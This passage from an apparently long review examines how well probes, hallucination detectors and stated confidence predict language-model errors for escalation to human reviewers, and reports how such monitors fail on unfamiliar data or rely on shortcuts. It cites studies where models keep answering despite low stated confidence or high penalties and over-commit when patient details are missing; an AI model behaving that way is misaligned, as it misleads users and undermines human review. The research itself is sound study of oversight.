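A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt, so its same-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Most studies record one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so a high AUROC may reflect only which questions are hard. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that reads the first few tokens of an answer. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems but 0.496 among answers to the same problem.

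But this method can't replace the subtraction, because a probe that runs before the answer also gives every attempt at a question the same score. Its same-question AUROC would be 0.5 even if it perfectly detected which facts the model holds.

Question-side information can also be useful. On familiar ParaRel topics, the outside predictor ranked answers much better than one-word-answer confidence did (AUROC 0.826 against 0.692). An organisation that receives the same kinds of question year after year could use it for escalation. If the mix shifts towards history, the predictor will escalate more cases to people. Its scores on a new topic may be close to arbitrary, as the AUROC of 0.576 suggests. If developers improve the model's knowledge of history, the predictor will keep escalating history questions until someone retrains it.

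### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

If hidden states contain much model-side information, a model should predict its own errors better than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Each learned from about 10,000 examples to predict both its own results and the other's.

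The headline comparison is uninformative. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%, but Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well. AUROC is a better guide:

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen's errors | Predicting Llama's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

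Qwen was the better predictor of both models. In two pairs of smaller models, one member was also better at predicting both. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a predictor's general ability matters more than access to its own state.

Their figures are consistent with a small self-advantage. Comparing the average of the two self-predictions in each pair with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels the differences in general ability. Self-prediction was ahead in all three pairs, by 0.005 to 0.013. With about 3,500 test questions, gaps of that size could be noise.

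An eight-billion-parameter predictor trained on the past successes and failures of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate, from the question alone, than predictors trained on one model each. Pooling the records helps because language models tend to get the same questions wrong. A developer may also be able to use a closed model's record to build a usable score for it, even though its hidden states are unavailable.

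Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that shared difficulty can also hide a real advantage in predicting a model's errors from its own hidden states. They trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict either the same model's errors or another's. They trained further probes on an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, a much stronger outside encoder than Sentence-BERT. On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states rarely predicted its errors much better than the alternatives did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected whether Llama knew a fact would usually predict whether Gemma answered correctly too.

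To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, self-prediction now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe's score and a perfect one. In a follow-up with a larger rival model, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC for the three original models. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the model retrieves facts as it processes the question. In mathematics, self-prediction had no advantage, even where the models disagreed.

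This is good evidence that some model-side information exists, but the disagreement test probably exaggerates its value. Suppose a probe that reads Llama's hidden state to predict Gemma's errors has learned to use signs that Llama will answer correctly. On questions where exactly one of the models is right, those signs would lead the probe to mispredict whether Gemma is right. The probe would not have this handicap in practice, when nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree about. An escalation gate has to work on all questions, where the difference between the probes was close to zero.

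Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion about stated confidence. They asked 20 leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For seven pairs of a model and a benchmark, they compared how well the model's own judgement, averaged over 20 repetitions, and the average judgement of all the models predicted that model's success. The group average had the higher AUROC in six pairs and was practically level in the seventh. Its mean AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the model's own judgement.

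Pooling many opinions usually reduces noise, so this result alone doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting tested for it more directly by checking whether a model that claimed it could answer a question did better than a model that claimed it could not answer the same question. The correlation was only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared for models with similar overall accuracy.

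One mathematics benchmark seemed an exception, but the reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked how confident they were. Moran and Whiting discount this result because they wanted to measure self-assessment without an attempt. For escalation, confidence based on an attempt is acceptable, though it takes more compute than a probe that runs before the answer.

### Question-only probes on new subjects

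The studies of self-prediction mostly tested on the kind of question used in training. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked at what happens when the subject changes. Their probe is simpler than the neural network that Seo and colleagues used. They average the hidden states for questions that the model answers correctly, average those for questions it gets wrong, and take the direction from the second average to the first:

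w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The score for a new question is the signed distance along this direction, w, from the midpoint of the two averages, μ, to the question's hidden state, h: (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained an outside predictor on question embeddings from OpenAI, which have 3,072 dimensions and come from a much more capable encoder than Sentence-BERT. The table gives the average AUROC over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

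| Test questions | Outside predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On familiar questions, the outside predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe did much better than the outside predictor on most of the new subjects. If subtracting the outside predictor's score from the probe's leaves a small or negative remainder on familiar data, that therefore doesn't show that the hidden state lacks model-side information or that the probe will transfer badly. The two predictors can rank familiar questions equally well using different information, and only some of that information remains useful when the subject changes.

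On GSM8K, the probe was barely better than guessing, and so was every other method. Directions learned from the narrower datasets transferred well only some of the time, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute to dataset-specific cues. Directions learned from TriviaQA transferred most reliably, probably because its questions are so varied.

They interpret the successful transfer as evidence of an internal signal of competence that is not in the question's text. Another explanation is that the probe detects how well known the subject of a question is. Among the people whose birth years one model got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and any model has probably learned a lot about both. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in a question alone accounted for a substantial part of a predictor's success on factual questions. Fame is question-side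 information, because it is much the same for every model, but it could still predict errors on new subjects. Seo and colleagues are right that topic shortcuts break easily, but this may not be true of everything an outside observer could learn from the question.

*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker transfer in Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, tested on nine medical datasets and five reading-comprehension datasets. Moving a probe from one medical dataset to another cut its average AUROC from 0.624 to 0.558, and moving one between reading-comprehension datasets cut it from 0.759 to 0.709. When probes were moved between medicine and reading comprehension, the average was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

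Training on several collections recovered most of the loss. A probe trained on eight medical collections scored 0.627 on the ninth, about the same as one trained on the ninth itself (0.637). Jafar and colleagues raised the score to 0.689 by keeping only the 250 of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers whose relationship to errors was most stable across collections. But 250 numbers picked at random gave 0.678, so most of the improvement came from using a smaller probe, which is less able to learn the peculiarities of its training data. There is little sign that the selection found a special signal of the model's knowledge.

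Simple features of the question can predict errors better than a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions from a set of premises. When predictions were made before the model answered, a predictor based on four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, transferred better than every hidden-state probe.

Other results favour probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict success on mathematics and coding problems. In most settings, the probes beat both question length and a predictor based on word frequencies. For one small mathematics model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.61 for length and 0.64 for word frequencies. These baselines are weak, since word frequencies capture little of what makes a problem hard, so we can't attribute the whole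 gap to information about the model. In a stronger comparison on competition problems, the probe predicted the model's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results, so its signal included something besides what people find hard.

The hidden state predicted difficulty for students better than difficulty for the model itself. Probes trained to predict the student ratings reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, while those trained to predict the model's success rate reached 0.40 to 0.64. The model's initial state also became less predictive of success as reasoning effort increased. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, from low to high, its success rate on mathematics rose from 87% to 92% and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of a more flexible probe fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so some of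 the information was still present in a form that the simple probe could not use.

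## Tests of hallucination detectors on unfamiliar data

The probes in the previous section mostly run before the model writes anything. A hallucination detector usually reads the finished answer and looks for content that is false or unsupported by the supplied documents. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) distinguish predictors from detectors by where a probe reads the model's hidden state. A predictor reads it just before the answer begins, and a detector near the answer's last token.

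An escalation pipeline would use predictors and detectors differently. A predictor can send a doubtful question straight to a person, so the system doesn't have to generate an answer. With a detector, the system drafts an answer, holds it while the detector scores it, and then releases it or passes it to a reviewer. The detector can catch errors that can't be predicted from the question. For example, if a contract requires 30 days' notice and the draft says 60, the error can be found only by reading the draft. But the draft also contains more cues that might mislead a detector, such as its length and format.

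A hallucination detector that runs before the model answers can outperform one that also reads the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh improved a probe by inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, this probe did better when run before the answer than an ordinary linear probe run after it.

### A rule that only recognises the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six language models. Human annotators marked the passages in these answers that the supplied text did not support. The answers come from three tasks: answering everyday questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured JSON records.

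The leading method was ReDeEP, which treats hallucination as more likely when the model attends little to the supplied text and its stored knowledge strongly alters the output. The comparison also included SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states, and semantic entropy probes, which predict how much repeated answers would differ in meaning. Dubanowska and colleagues added simple classifiers of their own, including logistic regression on the hidden state.

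Business descriptions contained hallucinations far more often than the other answers. The paper's figures imply that, for LLaMA-2-7B, 123 of the test set's 150 business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound ones (12%), which gives an AUROC of 0.71. The detectors' published scores were 0.70 for SAPLMA, 0.71 for semantic entropy probes and 0.73–0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP.

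A detector could easily learn this rule, because a linear probe on the model's activations identified the JSON task perfectly. To remove the effect, Dubanowska and colleagues scored each task separately. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-2-7B. (The last detector reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once.)

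| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP did worse than guessing on business descriptions, and logistic regression beat it on all three tasks. On LLaMA-3-8B, however, logistic regression did much better on questions (0.88 against 0.60) and slightly worse on the other two tasks. ReDeEP's added complexity therefore brought no consistent benefit.

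### From RAGTruth to other data

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. The random forest and the sparse-autoencoder probe fell by similar amounts. Detectors trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth also scored close to 0.5. ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD and did no better when tuned on it, so a failure to transfer doesn't explain its low score.

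Part of the loss may come from a change in what counts as an error. In RAGTruth, an answer counts as hallucinated if a person found any unsupported passage in it. For SQuAD, a language model judged whether each answer matched a reference. A detector could identify unsupported details accurately and still score badly on SQuAD.

Some of the near-random figures may also overstate how much the ranking worsened. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved the sparse-autoencoder probe between RAGTruth tasks, it often flagged every answer and got an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This suggests that they calculated its AUROC from yes-or-no predictions. A detector that flags everything would then get 0.5 even if its underlying scores still ranked the answers well. This does not seem to apply to SAPLMA, which also flagged every answer in some tests but had AUROCs other than 0.5. Its AUROC on SQuAD was only 0.55, so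 its ranking was poor.

Escalation can fail by overloading reviewers or by letting wrong answers reach users without review, and SAPLMA's results on SQuAD illustrate both. It flagged nearly every SQuAD answer when trained on all of RAGTruth, but caught only about 0.5% of the wrong answers when trained on just RAGTruth's question-answering examples.

Other studies also found that detectors performed much worse on unfamiliar data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons' activity in six subject areas and reported an average AUROC of 0.78 when they were tested in the area they were trained on and 0.56 in other areas. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and obtained AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63 on the third.

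### Planting a false clue

RAGTruth's link between task and hallucination arose by accident. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such links deliberately to vary their strength. They invented 20,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the fact, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise they chose the fact at random. They trained small language models on 10,000 of these profiles, so every statement in the training data was true of its subject.

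They then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of 2,000 new people, created by changing the middle names of known ones. Any city given for a new person counted as a hallucination, and the detectors had to tell the two groups apart.

A simple calculation shows why this gets harder as ρ rises. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. For a stranger, the probability that an ideal model should give to the city linked to the surname is

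ρ + (1 − ρ)/100

For a person whose birthplace the model doesn't know, the probability of its top answer is 1% when ρ = 0 and 90% when ρ = 0.9. For a person whose birthplace it has memorised, the probability is close to 100% in both cases. At ρ = 0.9, the gap between known and unknown people is therefore narrow enough for small variations in confidence to hide. Repeated sampling doesn't help much either, because the model gives the same city for an unknown person about nine times in ten. Probes have a related problem, because the surname also points to the right city for about nine in ten of the known people. The model can therefore answer for both groups in the same way, and its activations may then look much alike.

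The experiments followed this pattern. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but the AUROC of most detectors, including linear probes, fell sharply by ρ = 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the profiles to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. In a variant, they linked the wording of a question to the kind of fact it asked for. The AUROC of perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, started at about 1.0 and collapsed as the link grew stronger. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about strangers also worked less well at high ρ. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

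Wang and colleagues also prove that kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks, can be highly confident on inputs it has not seen. In their setup, 99% of the labels agree in one region of the inputs, and the labels elsewhere are random. Confidence is the size of the model's output, between 0 and 1. Under technical conditions, a model that fits its training data and generalises well will have a confidence near 0.98 on new inputs in the first region, so any lower threshold accepts them. New inputs would be easy to detect with a model that only memorised its training examples, but its predictions for them would be useless.

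However, high confidence in that region is justified as long as the data stay the same, because the confident prediction is right 99% of the time. Likewise, at ρ = 0.9, the surname would give the right city for about 90% of new people drawn from the same population. The experiment counts these guesses as errors because the people do not exist. Escalation is at risk if a shift breaks the link between surname and birthplace, because the same guess would then be right 1% of the time, still with 90% confidence. This would be a concept shift, so no monitor of the scores could detect it.

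To look for the effect outside a controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues gave factual questions to four existing models, including GPT-5. Their proxy for ρ was how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which is strongly associated with the phrase "computer scientist". The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers both rose with the strength of the association. On two open models, most detectors were barely better than random where the association was strongest. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because questions with strong associations may differ in other ways too.

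### Removing the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, offer a reply to the criticism that detectors do not transfer. A model's hidden state at the end of an answer also contains information about the question, including its subject, and a detector that relies on this can fail when the subject changes. Their method, question–answer orthogonal decomposition, removes part of it. If h_Q is the hidden state at the end of the question and h_A the one at the end of the answer, the part they keep is

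v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

If the question's state pointed due east, the formula would remove the east–west component of the answer's state and keep the north–south component. Yao and colleagues apply the formula to each layer separately, select the layers and neurons that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and train a small neural network on the result.

Yao and colleagues tested one version that uses only v and a joint version that also uses the question's hidden state. The question's state helps on familiar data because it reflects the topic and format shortcuts described in the previous section, but those shortcuts may not hold on a new subject. The researchers found that the part of the answer's state aligned with the question shifted most between general and biomedical questions, while v shifted least.

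In the main test of transfer, detectors trained on three sets of general questions were applied unchanged to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table compares their AUROC with that of detectors trained on BioASQ itself.

| Model | Joint, trained on BioASQ | v only, trained on BioASQ | Joint, transferred | v only, transferred | SAPLMA, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
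| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The joint version was better on familiar data for all four models, but v alone was better after transfer. Its scores of 0.72–0.78 are strong evidence that some detectors based on activations work on new data.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. The largest advantage over SAPLMA was 21 percentage points, on Qwen3-14B. But a detector that selected neurons the same way and used the answer's state without removing anything from it scored 0.66 on that model, so about half of the advantage came from something other than the projection. On Qwen3-30B, a detector that used the question's and answer's states side by side scored 0.76, almost as good as v. The results also varied between training runs. Averaged over five runs, the lead over SAPLMA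 was 26 points on Qwen3-14B but only 4 on Qwen3-30B.

More surprisingly, a detector that used only the question's hidden state scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the two Qwen models, better than one that used only the hidden state of the answer. Some information in the question's state evidently transfers to biomedicine. That information could be the model's knowledge of the subject or a general sign of difficulty. Yao and colleagues did not train an outside predictor on the question's text to find out which.

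BioASQ was also the only unfamiliar dataset in this test, and like the training sets it consists of factual questions. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on summaries, mathematics or long answers, or on data with a planted correlation like the surname. Yao and colleagues also didn't test whether a threshold chosen on general questions would let through a tolerable share of errors on biomedical ones.

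Other detectors measure how stable the model's processing is. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on trivia questions did only 5–16 percentage points worse on two other question sets than probes trained on those sets. Its measure depends on how common errors are, so these figures are not comparable with AUROC. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) uses fluctuations during the model's reasoning and reports that they remain informative in new domains where SAPLMA fails almost completely.

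### When two datasets share a shortcut

A detector can score well on an unfamiliar dataset while relying on a shortcut, if the shortcut also works there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in question-answering models, which find answers in a passage. Such a model may learn, for example, to choose a phrase near words from the question. To measure reliance on a known shortcut, the paper divides SQuAD questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, then compares the model's accuracy on the two groups.

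They ranked a group of models trained on SQuAD by their reliance on five such shortcuts and by their accuracy on various datasets. If out-of-domain accuracy revealed shortcuts, the two rankings would agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for held-out SQuAD questions, so accuracy on two of the unfamiliar datasets was a much worse guide to shortcut reliance than accuracy on familiar data. A developer who chose the model with the best accuracy on Natural Questions or NewsQA could get one that depended 23% more on shortcuts than the most robust model.

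Štefánik and colleagues also trained a model on each of the other datasets and tested it on SQuAD's shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost 15–16% of their accuracy when the shortcuts did not work, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. Some of the same shortcuts therefore work across these datasets. TriviaQA was still the best of the other datasets at exposing reliance on shortcuts, so sharing them does not always make a dataset a bad test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and Natural Questions were poor tests because of their unusual formats.

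Different hallucination detectors may rely on the same shortcuts, and answer length is a likely one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, both in its main datasets and in HaluEval, a common benchmark. Length alone often detected them as well as more complex methods did.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, which reads the source text, the question and the finished answer, so the detector also works on answers from closed models. On RAGTruth, its AUROC within each task was 0.77–0.88, depending on the observer, so its success did not depend on recognising the task. On HaluEval, without retraining, its AUROC varied by task, with 0.84–0.94 on questions, 0.68–0.80 on dialogue and 0.64–0.70 on summaries.

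The transfer was best on questions, where length was also most informative in RAGTruth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth questions and 0.52 on its summaries. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only RAGTruth answers of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so it was clearly detecting more than length. They did not repeat this check on HaluEval, where length could account for more of the success.

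Even a detector that ranks new answers well may need a different threshold. About 35% of the RAGTruth test answers contained a hallucination, but only about 10% of those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did. On the GPT answers, the best probe's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.76 to 0.40 at the default threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that users must set their own threshold if their answers contain hallucinations at a different rate.

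## Language models' confidence when answering, judging and coding

The detectors in the previous section examine a model's answer or hidden state from outside. Many escalation pipelines instead ask the model how confident it is or tell it to hand over cases when it is unsure. A model's handling of uncertainty involves three separate abilities. It may have a usable uncertainty signal, meaning that something in its internal state or output differs between its right and wrong answers. It may be able to state that uncertainty, for example as a percentage, and it may be able to act on it by abstaining or calling a person.

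If ordinary software escalates outputs whose stated confidence falls below a threshold, the model only has to have an internal signal of its uncertainty and state it. A model that decides for itself when to escalate must also act on that signal, and good calibration is no evidence that it will.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on the uncertainty they state. Their framework, RiskEval, tells the model how its answers will be scored: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. By the same cost comparison as in Chow's rule, a model whose chance of being right is c should answer only when

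c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The cut-off is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The experiments covered penalties from 0 to 100 and ten models released in 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test across many disciplines; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K. Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. This is correct behaviour, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the abstention rate hardly changed either. The models kept answering almost everything, even when their stated confidence was well below the cut-off. Also instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

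Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. For GPT-5-mini on HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score (divided by 1 + λ) from −0.54 to −0.09. Recovering most of the loss took only a few lines of code, which is a good argument for putting the threshold outside the model.

The claim that the models had good information and ignored it is less certain. On HLE, all ten still scored below zero at these penalties, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Their stated confidence there was far too high, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. GPQA gives better support for the claim. Nine of the ten models had a calibration error of 0.26 or less, and applying the formula improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over all penalties, rose from 0.16 to 0.26.

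The study also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. On HLE, thinking lowered its average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.76 and its calibration error from 0.74 to 0.47. Its score at high penalties rose from −0.80 to −0.61. If the model always answered, this score would equal its accuracy minus λ/(1 + λ), and the rise would correspond to an accuracy gain of about 19 percentage points. The confidence and calibration figures imply a similar gain, about 18 points, if the model was overconfident throughout. The higher score therefore seems to come from more right answers, with little sign that the model abstained more, even though its stated confidence was better calibrated.

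That comparison is between two modes of one model, so it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training. Reasoning also does not guarantee a good confidence signal, since Qwen3-Next-Thinking had a calibration error of 0.82 on the same questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues say the models rarely abstain because they have learned to always answer. They cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which reasoning models failed to decline unanswerable questions.

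### Fewer video frames

Most experiments on distribution shift change the subject or source of the questions. Another kind of shift only removes information, as when a camera drops frames or a patient forgets to mention a symptom. This is a hard test for escalation because the question's topic, wording and format stay the same, so a confidence score that relies on shortcuts in the input won't reflect the change. The model has to detect that information is missing.

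In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model, became less confident when it had less evidence. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from about 18 still frames and then from 6. Its average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and the median stayed at 0.9. In a separate run, the average probability of its chosen option rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model fails to detect when it lacks knowledge, because its stated confidence fell by about 3% when the number of frames fell by 67%.

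Confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does. Removing frames raised the model's error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a small fall in confidence was about right. With the threshold fixed at 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% while selective risk stayed at about 9%. The gate therefore worked as it should, sending more cases to people and keeping the error rate steady on the cases the model answered. Removing frames was a milder test than it sounds, because the model could still answer most of the questions from the remaining frames.

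The results are less reassuring when broken down by type of question. On questions about causes or the order of events, the gate escalated many more cases and selective risk fell. On descriptive questions, which ask who or what is in the video, coverage stayed at 81% while selective risk rose from 7% to 14%. That rise was only from 6 errors to 11, so it may be chance, but an average can stay steady even if the gate does not react to one group of cases. Under a harsher cut, in which the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, but the average probability of its chosen option fell by only 1 point.

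### Missing patient details

In medicine, missing information is an especially good reason to escalate, because a clinician can often obtain details that the model cannot. Such gaps are easy to overlook, since an incomplete description of a patient may read like a complete one.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (July 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash replied to the shortened conversations, and the same four models judged the replies. They judged a reply appropriate if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and over-committed if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing. Averaged over the four judges, the over-commitment rate was about 8% for Opus, 23% for Grok, 26% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini.

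Two independent clinicians reviewed a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One judged 30% of the replies over-committed and the other 48%, while the AI judges averaged 24%.

The deletion was crude. Of the 33 shortened prompts behind the sample, 14 were still answerable and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, where a medical caveat might be out of place. But these flaws don't account for the result. Of the 28 replies to clinical prompts that did lack necessary information, the stricter clinician judged 54% over-committed. Most of the prompts broke off mid-word, a fairly obvious sign of missing text, and the same clinician judged 58% of the replies to those prompts over-committed. Afrasyab did not ask the models for a confidence score, so the experiment tests whether they act on missing information, but not whether a confidence gate could have caught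 the failures.

A second experiment removed the patient's story from 100 multiple-choice exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The instructions pointed out this option, but the models chose another answer 10% to 20% of the time. Opus, the most careful model in conversation, did so most often, and it was again the worst of the four when Afrasyab repeated the test with 300 questions. How readily a model indicates that information is missing can apparently depend on the format of the task.

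*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) kept the clinical details in each question but replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". None of the five models tested chose the new option more than 38% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it in 19% of cases, half as often as GPT-4o. The wording may have lowered these rates, because the question was complete and only the correct option was missing. The newer models in Afrasyab's study, which were given the option "None of the other answers is correct", picked a wrong answer in 25% to 41% of questions from the same source. Both the models and the wording differed between the studies, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

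Although GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o at acting on uncertainty, it was better at stating it, which made it the better candidate for an external gate. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 0.8 on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Escalating answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 or lower would therefore have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. The study doesn't report how many correct answers this threshold would also have sent to people.

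### Training a model to abstain

If models do not abstain when they should, developers can try to train them to. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared two approaches using the open model Qwen3-14B. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on questions and receives a reward for each response. The other left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy of it, called a selector, to estimate whether a proposed answer is correct.

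The selector was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Terven and colleagues calibrated its scores on another 500 TriviaQA questions, then used it without refitting on NQ-Open, a set of questions drawn from Natural Questions. For comparison, they applied the same calibration to the original model's own estimate of whether an answer was true. The table gives results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 combined. The last row shows the reinforcement-learning variant with the highest average score.

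| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Coverage, NQ-Open | Selective risk, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The selector was better than the original estimate on both datasets, but on NQ-Open it withheld more than 90% of the answers, and 43% of the answers it did give were wrong. In an escalation pipeline, this would overload the human reviewers and still let errors through. Under the study's scoring rule, which penalised errors more heavily at the higher threshold, the selector did slightly worse on NQ-Open than a system that never answered.

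The main problem was that the model was right much less often on NQ-Open, and the calibration fitted on TriviaQA did not account for this. Only 54% of the accepted answers were correct at a threshold of 0.65, and 66% at 0.85. Ranking was a smaller problem. The selector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.79, but it still ranked unfamiliar answers about as well as the original estimate had ranked familiar ones (0.78).

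Some of the apparent errors were grading errors, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches to a list of answers. A partial human review found 19 NQ-Open answers that the grader had wrongly rejected. The corrected scores imply that the selector has a selective risk of about 35% and performs roughly as well as never answering.

Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results from one training run to the next. Terven and colleagues point out a difficulty that may affect other attempts. Their reward for a response is

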